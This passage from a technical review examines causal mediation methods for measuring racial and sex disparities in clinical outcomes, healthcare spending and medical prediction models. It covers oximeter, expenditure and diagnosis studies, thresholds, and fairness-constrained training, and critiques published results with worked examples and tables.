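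The researchers also repeated the analysis with oxygen as the only mediator, as an earlier study of oxygen treatment had done. Leaving out the other measurements changed the size of the estimated effect and sometimes its sign. Without breathing rate, for example, the oxygen reading stands in for everything else wrong with the patient's lungs. In the data simulated from simple equations, an estimator with a single mediator was off by nearly twice the true effect.

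The direct effects were inconsistent too. With oxygen and the other measurements as mediators, the direct effect of being Black was longer ventilation in the national data and shorter ventilation in Boston. A hospital therefore can't assume that an estimate from elsewhere applies to its own patients.

Selection may matter even more here than in the mortality study. The analysis included only admissions in which the patient had an oximeter reading followed by an arterial sample within five minutes. The mortality study used 38,844 patients from the Boston database, but only 4,897 admissions met the requirements here. Clinicians tend to take arterial samples from patients whose breathing worries them. A patient with a falsely reassuring oximeter reading may never have a sample taken, so the analysis could miss the patients the oximeter harms most.

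### Healthcare spending

*Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (Ou, He and colleagues, 2025) examines a year of spending, whereas intensive care records cover a few days. It uses an American household survey with 20,789 adults in 2009 and 19,508 in 2016. The outcome is total spending on a person's care, including payments by insurers and government programmes.

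They treated age, sex, region, marital status and family poverty as confounders, and arranged the mediators in four steps:

- socioeconomic status (income, education and employment)
- insurance
- health behaviours (smoking and physical activity)
- health status, including chronic conditions

*Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures Using Causal Path-Specific Effects* (Ou, 2025), the master's thesis that began the project, measured the effects of race along different causal paths. The later version instead equalises one mediator at a time and leaves race unchanged, as Jackson and VanderWeele's method does. Under the usual causal assumptions, both interpretations lead to the same formulas, so a reader who rejects the thesis's interpretation can still use the estimates.

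The direct part has the same formula as a natural direct effect with the disadvantaged group as the baseline. The table shows results for 2016. A value of 1.280 for socioeconomic status means that if Hispanic people had the same distribution of socioeconomic status as White people, their spending would be 1.280 times as high on the study's scale.

| Ratio in 2016 | White vs Black | White vs Asian | White vs Hispanic |
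|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 1.066 | 1.035 | 1.280 |
| Insurance | 0.995 | 1.003 | 1.245 |
| Health behaviours | 0.997 | 0.995 | 1.024 |
| Health status | 1.061 | 1.394 | 1.378 |
| Direct | 1.768 | 2.028 | 1.830 |
| Total | 2.084 | 2.561 | 3.371 |

The values in the rows don't multiply to the total, because each row changes a single part and leaves the rest unchanged. The results depend on the order of the mediators, though swapping health behaviours and health status made little difference.

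Ou and colleagues describe socioeconomic status and health status as the main contributors, which is true only among the mediators. In all three columns, the direct part is far larger than any mediator's. In the comparison of Black and White people, it accounts for about 78% of the total on a logarithmic scale, so most of that gap remains unexplained.

The researchers suggest several causes that the survey can't separate, including hardship in childhood, clinicians' biases and patients' distrust of clinicians. In comparisons between two minority groups, the direct part was close to 1 in 2009. That might mean White people receive different treatment from everyone else, or that they differ in something the survey left out.

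Ou and colleagues average the logarithm of spending and set it to zero for people who spent nothing, as if they had spent $1. This exaggerates some differences between groups. Suppose 90% of one group and 80% of another use any care, and everyone who does spends $2,000. Average spending is only 12.5% higher in the first group, but the ratio on this scale is exp(0.10 × ln 2,000) = 2.14. If the survey recorded spending in cents, the ratio would be 3.39. With spending in dollars, a difference of 7.5 percentage points in the share who use care would be enough to produce a ratio of about 1.77. The direct part for Black and White people therefore does not mean that White people spend 77% more than Black people in similar circumstances.

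Health status is also difficult to interpret. Earlier research found worse health in minority groups, yet giving Hispanic people the recorded health of White people would raise their spending by 38%. Ou and colleagues suggest that White people may have more diagnosed disease because they have better access to screening. If so, a Hispanic person may be sicker than a White person with the same diagnoses, because the Hispanic person is more likely to have an undiagnosed illness. The direct part would then understate the difference in spending between people who need the same care.

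The results for insurance are easier to connect to a policy. Between 2009 and 2016, as the Affordable Care Act expanded coverage, insurance's contribution to the gap between White and Asian people fell from 1.085 to 1.003. For Hispanic people it fell only from 1.265 to 1.245. Data from two years can't prove that the law caused the change, but insurance is a mediator that a government can act on. Policymakers can't target the direct effect in the same way until someone finds out what it contains.

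### A checklist for a direct effect

Each explanation below can create a direct effect, and two of them can cancel each other out, so an analyst should check them even when the estimate is close to zero.

- **Selection.** Does race or sex influence who enters the data? The Australian researchers could check this against the census. The same question applies to the schizophrenia data of Kashyap and colleagues, which include only patients already diagnosed with psychosis. If clinicians diagnose psychosis too readily in Black patients, the data will contain more Black patients who never had schizophrenia, and the direct effect will look smaller than it should.
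- **Missing mediators.** What else could connect the attribute to the outcome? If adding income or childhood hardship shrinks the direct effect, part of it probably ran through that variable. If the analyst can't measure a likely mediator, the report should name it.
- **Coarse measurement.** Does the same entry mean the same thing in both groups? A more accurate test in a sample of patients can answer this, as arterial blood does for the oximeter. The sample should not depend on which patients already worried their clinicians.
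- **Unequal treatment.** Do clinicians make different decisions about patients who are alike? Patient records rarely settle this. An experiment on clinicians, like the lupus study, gives much stronger evidence of discrimination.

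## Measuring the effects in a model's predictions

A clinical prediction model may reproduce, shrink or enlarge the effects of sex or race on recorded diagnoses. To find out which, an analyst computes the same effects with the prediction Ŷ in place of the outcome Y. This is easier in one respect than measuring the effects on Y, because the analyst can run the model on any input values.

### Relabelling patients

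To measure the direct effect of sex on each woman's score, the analyst changes only her sex field to male, reruns the model and takes the difference between the two scores. The natural direct effect is the average of these differences, with the women weighted to match the age distribution of all patients.

We can redo the chest-pain example this way by treating its rates as scores. Women score 0.10 without typical chest pain and 0.40 with it, while men score 0.20 and 0.60. Typical chest pain is recorded for 40% of the women and 60% of the men. The women's average score is 0.22, and relabelling them as men raises it to 0.36, so the direct effect is 0.14, as before.

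Relabelling alone can't give the indirect effect, because it leaves the women's symptoms unchanged. The analyst also needs the men's records. The men's average score is 0.44 and the relabelled women's is 0.36, so the indirect effect is 0.08.

The weights matter more for the indirect effect than for the direct effect. Suppose, as earlier, that being over 65 adds 0.10 to anyone's score, and that 60% of the men and 40% of the women are over 65. The men's average is then 0.45 and the relabelled women's is 0.35. Without weights, the indirect effect would appear to be 0.10, but 0.02 of this is due to age. The direct effect is 0.14 with or without weights, because relabelling adds the same amount at every age.

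Knowing the model also removes the hardest part of the doubly robust formula, the term with the extreme weights. This term corrects an outcome model by the difference between actual and predicted outcomes. If the outcome is the model's own score, the analyst can use the model itself as the outcome model, and this difference is zero. The analyst then needs to predict a patient's sex only from the few confounders, not from 768 numbers.

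Relabelling also shows what happens to each patient. The analyst can count how many women's flags would change, even if the changes cancel out on average. This isn't possible for routes through mediators, because nobody observes the symptoms that a woman would have had as a man. Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, offer an upper limit on the share of people whose decision would change. If the model flags a share p of patients in the baseline condition and a share q after the change along the chosen routes, the limit is

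2 · [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)].

With flag rates of 22% and 44%, the limit is 93%, which gives a hospital almost no information. The limit is informative only when the model flags very few patients or nearly all of them.

### Generating a counterfactual record

Another approach is to generate the whole record a patient would have had with a different attribute and run the model on it. Pfohl and colleagues tried this with 129,633 adults admitted to Stanford's hospital from 2010 onwards. They used what was on record by midnight on the day of admission to predict whether a patient would stay at least seven days (20.1% did) or die in hospital (2.3%). Each record consisted of 368,117 yes-or-no entries, such as whether the patient had ever had a certain diagnosis or prescription.

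The researchers generated the counterfactual records with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a patient's record into a small set of numbers that represent hidden background factors. The decoder reconstructs the record and the outcome from those numbers and the patient's race. To generate a counterfactual record, the researchers kept the background numbers, changed the race and ran the decoder. They trained the networks so that the background numbers would have a similar distribution in every racial group, because otherwise the numbers could carry information about race.

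They then compared predictions for the original and generated records, using only pairs with the same outcome. Before they penalised differences between these predictions, changing a Black patient's race to any other group lowered the predicted chance of a long stay on average, and changing other patients' race to Black raised it. In the data, 23.9% of Black patients and 20.4% of White patients had long stays.

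The model for deaths showed a similar pattern for patients whose race was "Unknown", 7.2% of whom died. Interpreting every such difference causally is risky. Here, "Unknown" means the entry is missing, and the sickest patients may be the least able to answer questions about themselves.

Pfohl and colleagues nearly eliminated the differences by penalising them during training. An ordinary model had an AUROC of 0.851 for predicting long stays and 0.893 for predicting deaths. The strongest penalty lowered these to 0.843 and 0.800.

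These comparisons combine the direct and indirect effects, since both the race and the record change. They can also include spurious effects. The researchers treated age as part of the record when they studied race, so changing a patient's race could also change their age. An analyst who trusted the generated records could separate the direct effect by first changing only the race field and then replacing the record.

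Pfohl and colleagues warn that different causal processes can produce the same data, and that the autoencoder may have learned the wrong one. A predictor that passes their test could therefore still be unfair. In the chest-pain example, one generator might predict that every woman with typical chest pain would also have it as a man, as would a third of the other women. Another might give every woman a 60% chance of typical chest pain as a man, whatever her actual symptoms. Both reproduce the recorded shares of 40% for women and 60% for men.

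| Change in score if a woman were a man | Chest pain carries over | Chest pain drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| Woman with typical chest pain | +0.20 | +0.04 |
| Woman without it | +0.23 | +0.34 |
| Average | +0.22 | +0.22 |

The generators produce the same total effect but different results for every individual woman, and no amount of data on real patients would show which generator is right. This is a serious problem for a criterion meant to protect individuals.

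### Later work on generated records

Rissanen and Marttinen (2021) later found more reason for caution. In *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*, they used simulated data with known effects to test the type of autoencoder that Pfohl and colleagues had adapted. It worked when every variable followed a bell curve. When the hidden cause was a yes-or-no variable but the network modelled it with a bell curve, the estimates stayed wrong however much data the researchers added. They also found two solutions that fitted the data equally well but implied different causal effects, although this rarely happened when training began from random starting values.

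They also found that if several variables are correlated for reasons unrelated to the hidden cause, the network may model those correlations instead of the hidden cause. This is a particular concern for medical records, where a diagnosis, the drug that treats it and the follow-up visits are often correlated in this way. Rissanen and Marttinen studied the effect of a treatment in a somewhat different causal graph, so their results don't measure the error in Pfohl's estimates.

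Other researchers have built more knowledge of the causal graph into the generator. *VACA* (2021) introduced an autoencoder whose structure follows a given causal graph, and used German credit data to compare classifiers trained on all the variables, all except sex, or only those that sex does not influence. But the analyst has to draw the graph, which is very hard to do for a full patient record.

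Generators have improved most for images. In *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025), Ma, Quinzan and colleagues generate chest X-rays as they might look if the patient's self-reported race were different. They use a diffusion model, which creates an image by gradually removing noise. They add a step intended to remove information about race from the compressed image, and the model then rebuilds the X-ray for the chosen race. They use a statistical test to check whether a diagnostic model's outputs change.

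In simulations with 1,000 diagnostic models, the test detected 96.1% of the biased models and wrongly flagged 22.0% of the fair or nearly fair ones. On two collections of real X-rays, it detected 96.3% and 95.7% of the strongly biased models and wrongly flagged 15.3% and 14.7% of the least biased. The X-ray results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers used their own generator's compressed images to decide which models were biased.

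The method also assumes that race is independent of everything else that shapes the image, including anatomy. If an enlarged heart is more common in one group, its appearance carries information about race. Removing that information could change the signs of disease, and a good diagnostic model should then change its prediction. Ma and colleagues aim to keep the disease unchanged. If the generator does this, their test is closer to measuring a direct effect than a total effect.

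### From scores to flags

The effects also depend on whether the analyst examines the model's scores or its yes-or-no flags. In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company that hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. An accurate model based only on sex gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man a score of 0.51. If the company hires everyone with a score of at least 0.5, it hires all the men and no women, which widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

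The threshold adds an amount M, called the margin complement, to the score. M is 0.49 for each man and −0.49 for each woman, so the threshold accounts for 98 of the 100 points of difference between men and women. The direct effect on the flag is the direct effect on the score plus the direct effect on M, and the same holds for the indirect and spurious effects.

Plečko and Bareinboim also prove that, under the Standard Fairness Model, the best possible score has the same direct, indirect and spurious effects as the outcome. This score gives each patient the true average outcome of patients with the same attribute, record and confounders, E[Y | x, w, z]. The formula for the nested average uses this same quantity, so the effects on the score and on the outcome are equal. Any amplification must therefore come from the threshold or from errors in the score.

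A hidden cause breaks this link between the true effects, but not between the computed ones. In the earlier example, where the heart scan was missing from the data, clinicians ignored chest pain, so the true indirect effect on their diagnoses was zero. A model trained on the same records would use chest pain as a substitute for the scan, so the true indirect effect on its scores would be 8 percentage points.

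In the chest-pain example, the direct effect on the scores is 14 points and the indirect effect is 8 points. The effects on the flags depend on the threshold.

| Threshold | Women flagged | Relabelled women flagged | Men flagged | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 40% | 100% | 100% | 60 points | 0 points |
| 0.30 | 40% | 40% | 60% | 0 points | 20 points |
| 0.50 | 0% | 40% | 60% | 40 points | 20 points |

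With a threshold of 0.30, the sex field never changes a flag, although it adds at least 0.10 to every score. An analyst who looked only at the flags would miss this direct effect, which would appear in the flags as soon as the hospital moved the threshold. So it makes sense to report the threshold and the effects on both the scores and the flags.

Plečko and Bareinboim applied the idea to intensive-care patients in Boston. In their scenario, clinicians keep half of the patients in the most acute unit, choosing those with the highest predicted risk of dying or staying more than ten days. The direct effect made Black patients less likely than White patients to be in that half, and the threshold enlarged this effect. The researchers computed each patient's contribution to the average and found that the threshold had a large effect for only a small minority of patients, whom they recommend the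 hospital examine separately.

In the mortality study, Black patients in Boston also had a lower risk of death than White patients with similar records, possibly because of differences in which patients are admitted to intensive care. A model can learn that pattern accurately. If a risk threshold determines who is monitored, a modest difference in risk can lead to a larger difference in monitoring.

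### Four baseline models

For each of four diseases, Kashyap and colleagues compared the effects in their data with those in the predictions of a baseline model, trained without any attempt to make it fairer. For heart attack, lupus and diabetes, the baseline is a logistic regression on the foundation model's 768 numbers, the patient's demographic details and how often they use care. For schizophrenia, it is a neural network trained for that task alone. In the table, 0.01 is one percentage point, and positive numbers mean more diagnoses or flags for men or for Black patients.

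| | Direct, data | Direct, model | Indirect, data | Indirect, model | Spurious, data | Spurious, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack (men vs women) | 0.003 | 0.073 | 0.008 | 0.153 | −0.001 | −0.005 |
| Lupus (men vs women) | −0.002 | −0.038 | 0.000 | −0.012 | 0.000 | −0.002 |
| Type 2 diabetes (Black vs White) | 0.014 | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.059 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Schizophrenia (Black vs White) | 0.018 | 0.120 | 0.017 | 0.015 | −0.016 | −0.069 |

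The direct effect is larger in the model than in the data for all four diseases. Kashyap and colleagues report increases ranging from a factor of 2.4 for diabetes to 24 for heart attack, and conclude that the heart-attack model introduces a direct bias against women that is not in the data. For heart attack, the difference of 7 percentage points is more informative than the ratio, which means little because the confidence interval for the effect in the data runs from −0.003 to 0.004.

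Some of this increase may come from the threshold that Kashyap and colleagues used to convert the scores into flags. This threshold jointly optimises sensitivity (the share of patients with the diagnosis whom the model flags) and specificity (the share of patients without it whom the model doesn't flag). When a disease is rare, such a threshold usually flags far more patients than have the disease. The model's total effect for heart attack is 0.226, so the model would flag at least 22.6% of patients if they were all men.

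A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Each patient's risk of a rare disease is either 0.5% or 3%, and the model's scores equal the true risks.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a 3% risk | 20% | 40% |
| Share who get the disease | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Share flagged, with a threshold of 1% | 20% | 40% |

A 1% threshold gives a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 71%. Flagging everyone or no one would make one of these figures zero, so balancing the two would lead to this threshold. The disease rate differs between men and women by 0.5 percentage points and the share flagged differs by 20 points, even though the model has learned no bias.

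Much of the increase in Kashyap and colleagues' models could have arisen in the same way. We can't tell how much from the comparison with diagnoses, because Kashyap and colleagues report the models' effects only for flags. They write that evaluating causal effects on a model's output requires yes-or-no labels, but the definitions work just as well for scores.

The scores themselves may also exaggerate the effects, even before anyone sets a threshold. The paper's tables give calibration figures of 0.387 for the heart-attack model, 0.253 for lupus, 0.388 for diabetes and 0.065 for schizophrenia. If these are average differences between predicted and observed risk, as such figures usually are, the scores are far from true probabilities, and Plečko and Bareinboim's result would not apply. Relabelling patients and comparing their scores would show how much of the direct effect comes from each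 source.

In the schizophrenia results, the direct effect rises by 10 percentage points, while the indirect effect hardly changes. The threshold could still be the cause, since in the chest-pain example a threshold of 0.15 more than quadrupled the direct effect and removed the indirect one.

### A direct effect without the attribute

The definitions also let us check these estimates. A model that does not use sex has a natural direct effect of exactly zero when its other inputs stay the same. Kashyap and colleagues trained versions of their models without race and gender, so we can compare the estimates for those versions with zero. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

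| Direct effect | Baseline model | Model without race and gender |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.073 (0.032 to 0.077) | 0.058 (0.017 to 0.062) |
| Lupus | −0.038 (−0.047 to −0.025) | −0.089 (−0.094 to −0.077) |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.033 (0.027 to 0.050) | 0.047 (0.041 to 0.078) |
| Schizophrenia | 0.120 (0.104 to 0.134) | 0.014 (−0.004 to 0.030) |

For the first three diseases, the intervals exclude zero, probably because the researchers reduced the number of mediators before estimating the effects. This explanation is inferred from the definitions and is not a finding of the paper. If the researchers kept the best 20% of the 768 numbers, about 614 were no longer listed as mediators, but the model still used them. Any influence of sex through those 614 numbers would then count as direct. Errors in the estimator could also contribute.

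The heart-attack model's baseline direct effect of 7.3 percentage points may therefore come mostly from information about sex elsewhere in the record, with the sex field itself contributing little. By contrast, the schizophrenia model's estimated direct effect falls from 12 points to 1.4 without race and gender, and the interval includes zero. This is consistent with the original model relying heavily on the race field.

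Relabelling would avoid the problem, because the analyst can hold all 768 numbers fixed instead of selecting among them. Kashyap and colleagues relabel patients in one of the training methods they test. The analyst would still need to check whether the foundation model receives the patient's sex. If it does, the 768 numbers can change with the sex field, and the analyst has to decide whether that change is part of the direct effect.

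### The sign of the indirect effect

The signs of the effects also need checking. Kashyap and colleagues give a formula in which the total effect is the direct effect minus the indirect effect, but their tables follow the opposite rule.

| Baseline model | Direct minus indirect | Direct plus indirect | Total effect in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | −0.080 | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| Lupus | −0.026 | −0.050 | −0.050 |
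| Type 2 diabetes | −0.026 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.105 | 0.135 | 0.134 |

The tables seem to use the definition with the opposite sign, as Zhang and colleagues do in the oximeter study. The heart-attack results make it unlikely that the indirect effects follow the stated formula and the totals are wrong. Kashyap and colleagues report that being male is positively correlated with the baseline model's predictions, more strongly than with the diagnoses. A total effect of 0.226 fits this, while −0.080 would mean that the model flags men less often. The table of baseline effects above therefore keeps the reported signs.

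The uncertainty about signs carries over into the paper's conclusions. For heart attack, the authors take a positive indirect effect to mean that records typical of men lead to more flags, which agrees with the tables. For the other three diseases, they interpret the sign the other way round:

- **Lupus:** they conclude that records typical of men lead to more diagnoses, but the tables imply fewer.
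- **Type 2 diabetes and schizophrenia:** they conclude that records typical of White patients lead to more diagnoses, but the tables imply that this is true of records typical of Black patients.

Plečko and Bareinboim appear to make a similar mistake in *Mind the Gap*. In an example about salaries, they correctly take a negative indirect effect to mean that the mediators favour men, the comparison group. In the intensive-care example, White patients are the comparison group, so their formula implies that a negative indirect effect means the mediators make Black patients less likely to receive acute care, but they interpret it as making Black patients more likely to receive it.

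The direction of the indirect effect matters most for diabetes. Kashyap and colleagues link this effect to older scores that underestimate risk in Black patients, which would be a reason to reduce it. But if the tables are right, the records raise the number of Black patients whom the model flags. Reducing the indirect effect would then lower that number, and the model could underestimate Black patients' risk as the older scores do.

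## Training a model to remove chosen effects

When a developer deletes an input, training shifts weight to the inputs that remain. A model without the sex field may therefore lose its direct effect of sex but gain a larger indirect one. Plečko and Bareinboim define a target that rules this out. If S is the set of effects a hospital wants to remove, the causally fair predictor is the function f that minimises the average loss E[L(Y, f(X, Z, W))] under these conditions:

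- NDE(f) = 0 if S contains the direct effect, and NDE(f) = NDE(Y) otherwise.
- NIE(f) = 0 if S contains the indirect effect, and NIE(f) = NIE(Y) otherwise.
- The spurious effect follows the same rule, separately for each group.

This turns their rule for acceptable pathways into a target for training.

### The cost of each path in a linear example

Suppose X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, nothing confounds it, and

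W = X + noise, Y = X + W + noise.

The two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. W might be a blood marker and Y a measure of how severe a disease becomes. Changing X from 0 to 1 raises Y by 1 directly and by another 1 through W. The best prediction of Y is X + W. Its average squared error is 1, which no model can avoid because it comes from the noise in Y.

The table compares this with other linear predictions. The last column gives the squared error on top of the unavoidable 1.

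| Prediction | How it arises | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X + W | No constraint | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| W + 0.5 | Remove direct, keep indirect | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| X + 0.5 | Remove indirect, keep direct | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 1 | Remove both | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.2W + 0.4 | Drop X and refit | 0 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| 2X | Drop W and refit | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| W − X + 1 | Require only a zero total effect | −1 | 1 | 1 |

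Removing the direct effect adds only 0.25 to the mean squared error, because the prediction W + 0.5 misses Y by X − 0.5 plus the noise, and (X − 0.5)² is always 0.25. Removing both effects leaves only a constant prediction, so the mean squared error is the variance of Y, which is 3.

Refitting the model without X or without W does not give a causally fair predictor. Dropping X gives a slightly smaller error than W + 0.5, but the indirect effect grows from 1 to 1.2 because W now acts partly as a proxy for X. Dropping W is worse in this respect because it doubles the direct effect.

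The last row has a total effect of zero because a direct effect of −1 cancels an indirect effect of 1. Two patients with the same blood marker get predictions that differ by 1 if their X differs. This can be defended, because W − X is the part of the marker that X did not cause. Each patient would get the same prediction under either value of X, as Kusner's counterfactual fairness requires. But a hospital that has ruled out any direct use of race or sex would have to reject this model, and couldn't detect the problem from the total effect alone.

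This row also helps explain why removing both effects adds 2 to the prediction error. Making the prediction independent of X adds 1, and discarding the individual variation in W that is unrelated to X adds the other 1.

The error added by removing an effect depends on the order of removal. Removing the direct effect adds 0.25 if the developer removes it first and 0.75 if the developer has already removed the indirect effect. Plečko and Bareinboim average over the possible orders, which gives 0.5 for the direct effect and 1.5 for the indirect effect. Each removal narrows the gap between the groups' average predictions by 1, so removing the direct effect narrows the gap three times as much per unit of added error.

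They found a similar pattern when predicting the salaries of American government employees. Removing the indirect effect of gender cost the most accuracy, and removing the direct effect gave the best ratio of gap reduction to error. (Their own linear example has no intercept, so removing the direct effect costs 0.5 there. Their formula for removing both effects also halves a term that should count in full.)

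### Constrained likelihood and the problem of new patients

The method that Nabi and Shpitser proposed in 2018 builds the constraint into the fitting of the statistical models:

1. The analyst chooses models for the outcome and, if necessary, for the mediators and the attribute, together with a formula g that estimates the unacceptable effect from them.
2. The analyst sets a tolerated range for that effect, from a to b.
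3. A program searches for the model parameters α that make the recorded data most probable while keeping the estimated effect in the range: maximise L(data; α) subject to a ≤ g(data; α) ≤ b.

The fitted models describe a hypothetical "fair world" that is as close to the real one as the constraint allows, but new patients come from the real world. If clinicians record women's chest pain differently from men's, and the hospital considers that causal path unacceptable, a new female patient's record will already reflect the difference. The outcome model would then receive symptoms that do not follow the fair-world distribution.

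Nabi and Shpitser respond by ignoring the patient's own mediators and averaging over the values she might have had in the fair world:

prediction = Σw E*[Y | x, w, z] · P*(w | x, z),

where the asterisks mark fair-world models. The prediction now depends only on her sex and confounders such as age. With an estimator that also constrains the model of the attribute, it depends on the confounders alone.

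This would make most clinical models nearly useless. A heart-attack score, for example, depends on the patient's chest pain and blood tests. In the linear example, replacing W with its average for the patient's group changes the prediction from W + 0.5 to X + 0.5 and raises the added error from 0.25 to 1.25.

Constraining the model lowered accuracy by different amounts in Nabi and Shpitser's own experiments. In a model predicting whether Florida defendants would reoffend, the direct effect of being Black multiplied the odds by 1.3. Constraining this ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while dropping race lowered it to 64.0%. In a model predicting whether people had a high income, removing the effects of sex that ran directly or through marital status lowered accuracy from 82% to 72%. Dropping sex did not lower accuracy, but it did not remove the effect that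 Nabi and Shpitser had defined as discrimination.

The constraint can also fail to remove an effect if the effect is estimated badly. In a simulation with a direct effect of about 3, Nabi and Shpitser deliberately used a wrong outcome model and constrained the estimated effect to between −0.5 and 0.5. A more robust estimator, applied to the constrained model, still found an effect of 3.07, so the training had not removed the effect.

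*Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* reduces the loss of information by fitting the models to past and new patients together, treating the new patients' outcomes as missing. The constraint also covers the distribution of the confounders, and the prediction can use each patient's actual mediators. In simulations with 5,000 people, the average squared error was 1.00 without a constraint, 3.50 with the 2018 method and 1.17 with the best new version. The paper also rewrites the outcome model so that, if the unacceptable routes include the direct one, the unacceptable effect is a single coefficient that a developer can set to zero.

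The drawback is that the software must refit everything whenever new patients arrive. That may be feasible for a monthly list of people to invite for screening. In an emergency department, it would mean refitting for every patient, and a patient's score could depend on who else had come in.

### Correcting each patient's record

The method in Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* fits the model without constraints and corrects the patient's record when the model makes a prediction. Suppose both paths in the linear example are unacceptable and X = 0 is the baseline. For a patient with X = 1 and W = 1.6, the uncorrected prediction is 2.6.

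1. The equation for W predicts 1 for this patient, which leaves 0.6 unexplained.
2. The software recomputes W as if X were 0 and adds the unexplained part back, which gives 0.6.
3. It puts the corrected W and X = 0 into the outcome equation and predicts 0.6.

If only the path through W is unacceptable, the software keeps X = 1 in the last step and predicts 1.6. For a second patient with X = 1 and W = 0.3, it would predict −0.7 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. The two patients' predictions differ by 1.3, as they did before the correction. Averaging over W would instead give both patients the same prediction.

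Correcting one mediator requires recomputing any others it affects. For example, if a woman's corrected record contains typical chest pain, the software must also recompute whether a clinician would have ordered a troponin test.

The choice of baseline affects the level of the scores. Correcting both paths leaves predictions unchanged for patients with X = 0 and lowers them by an average of 2 for patients with X = 1. If women are the baseline in a heart-attack model, the correction moves men's scores to the level of women's, even if the women's scores were the ones that were too low.

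The method also assumes that the attribute does not influence the unexplained part. If the true equation for W contains an interaction between sex and age that the developer left out, the interaction ends up in the unexplained part and the correction does not remove it. Chiappa therefore splits this part in two and trains an autoencoder so that the portion used for prediction depends on the attribute as little as possible. But as with generated records, different autoencoders can fit the same data and give individual patients different corrections.

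### A penalty during training

Neural networks learn by gradually reducing a loss, so a developer can add the unwanted effects to that loss. Di Stefano and colleagues did this for the direct effect in 2020. Plečko and Bareinboim's version covers all the effects, and the training minimises

E[L(Y, f)] + λ · [(NDE(f) − tD)² + (NIE(f) − tI)² + (SE0(f) − t0)² + (SE1(f) − t1)²].

SE0 and SE1 are the spurious effects in the two groups. Each target t is 0 if the hospital wants to remove the effect, and otherwise equals the effect on the recorded outcome. If a model has a direct effect of 0.14 and the target is 0, the penalty is 0.0196 times λ. Training can then reduce the loss by making the network use sex less, as long as the penalty falls by more than the prediction error rises.

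The trained network scores a new patient from her own record, with no averaging or correction. But the penalty applies to average effects, so a model can satisfy it with opposite effects in younger and older patients that cancel out. The penalty usually has to apply to scores rather than yes-or-no flags, because flags change in jumps and this kind of training needs gradual changes. A small effect remaining in the scores may still produce a large effect on the flags.

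The weight λ has to be just large enough to enforce the targets. Plečko and Bareinboim search for it by repeatedly halving a range of values. They train a network with λ at the middle of the range and test on held-out data whether its effects differ from the targets. If any effect differs, they try a larger λ, and otherwise a smaller one. With few held-out patients, the search could end at a λ that is too small if the test fails to detect a remaining effect.

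### Fair resampling and dropping features

Kashyap and colleagues also tested a method they call causally fair resampling, adapted from work by Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser in 2019. It learns altered distributions of the attribute and the mediators that minimize the unwanted effect, as estimated by weighting, and then averages the model's predictions over them. If it averaged fully over every mediator, the predictions would depend only on the confounders, and the direct and indirect effects would both be zero. In their tests, some indirect effects remained large, so the resampled models evidently still used much of the record.

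The simplest methods select features before training. Kashyap and colleagues tried three:

- **Unawareness** drops race and gender.
- **"Unbiased" selection** drops the features whose averages differ most between the two groups, relative to their spread.
- **Greedy selection** scores each feature on both its value for prediction and its difference between groups, and keeps the features with the best balance.

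None of these methods uses a causal graph. A feature can differ between men and women only because their ages differ, and dropping it would remove a spurious effect rather than an indirect one. A feature can also reflect a harmless difference in disease between them.

### Heart attack and type 2 diabetes

For each of four diseases, Kashyap and colleagues compared a baseline model with ten alternatives. In the first two trials, they wanted to reduce both the direct and the indirect effect on flags. The tables here follow the paper's appendix, which differs in places from its main text.

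| | Heart attack: AUROC | Direct | Indirect | Diabetes: AUROC | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.812 | 0.073 | 0.153 | 0.723 | 0.033 | 0.059 |
| Unawareness | 0.814 | 0.058 | 0.149 | 0.722 | 0.047 | 0.049 |
| Fair resampling | 0.808 | 0.007 | 0.107 | 0.743 | 0.020 | 0.041 |
| Greedy selection | 0.757 | −0.005 | 0.074 | 0.682 | −0.010 | 0.018 |
| "Unbiased" selection | 0.695 | −0.006 | 0.027 | 0.641 | 0.000 | 0.014 |
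| Penalty on all effects | 0.663 | −0.032 | 0.029 | 0.689 | −0.011 | 0.009 |
| Penalty on direct | 0.674 | −0.028 | 0.005 | 0.675 | 0.001 | −0.005 |
| Penalty on indirect | 0.665 | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.658 | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| Penalty on spurious | 0.673 | −0.011 | 0.005 | 0.518 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

For heart attack, resampling removed nearly all of the direct effect and barely lowered AUROC, but 70% of the indirect effect remained. The models with much smaller indirect effects were all less accurate. This fits the linear example, where the mediator contains information about individuals that the attribute does not.

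The penalty on all effects produced a real case of the cancellation in W − X + 1. The model had a direct effect of −0.032, which now worked against men, and an indirect effect of 0.029. These summed to a total effect of −0.003, which looks like success on its own.

For diabetes, resampling gave the highest AUROC of any model, 0.743, but left significant direct and indirect effects. The penalty on all effects gave an AUROC of 0.689. Kashyap and colleagues report that it eliminated both effects, by which they mean that the confidence intervals include zero. The interval for the direct effect runs from −0.029 to 0.035, so it also includes the baseline's 0.033. The evidence that the indirect effect shrank is stronger, since its interval ends at 0.020, below the baseline's 0.059.

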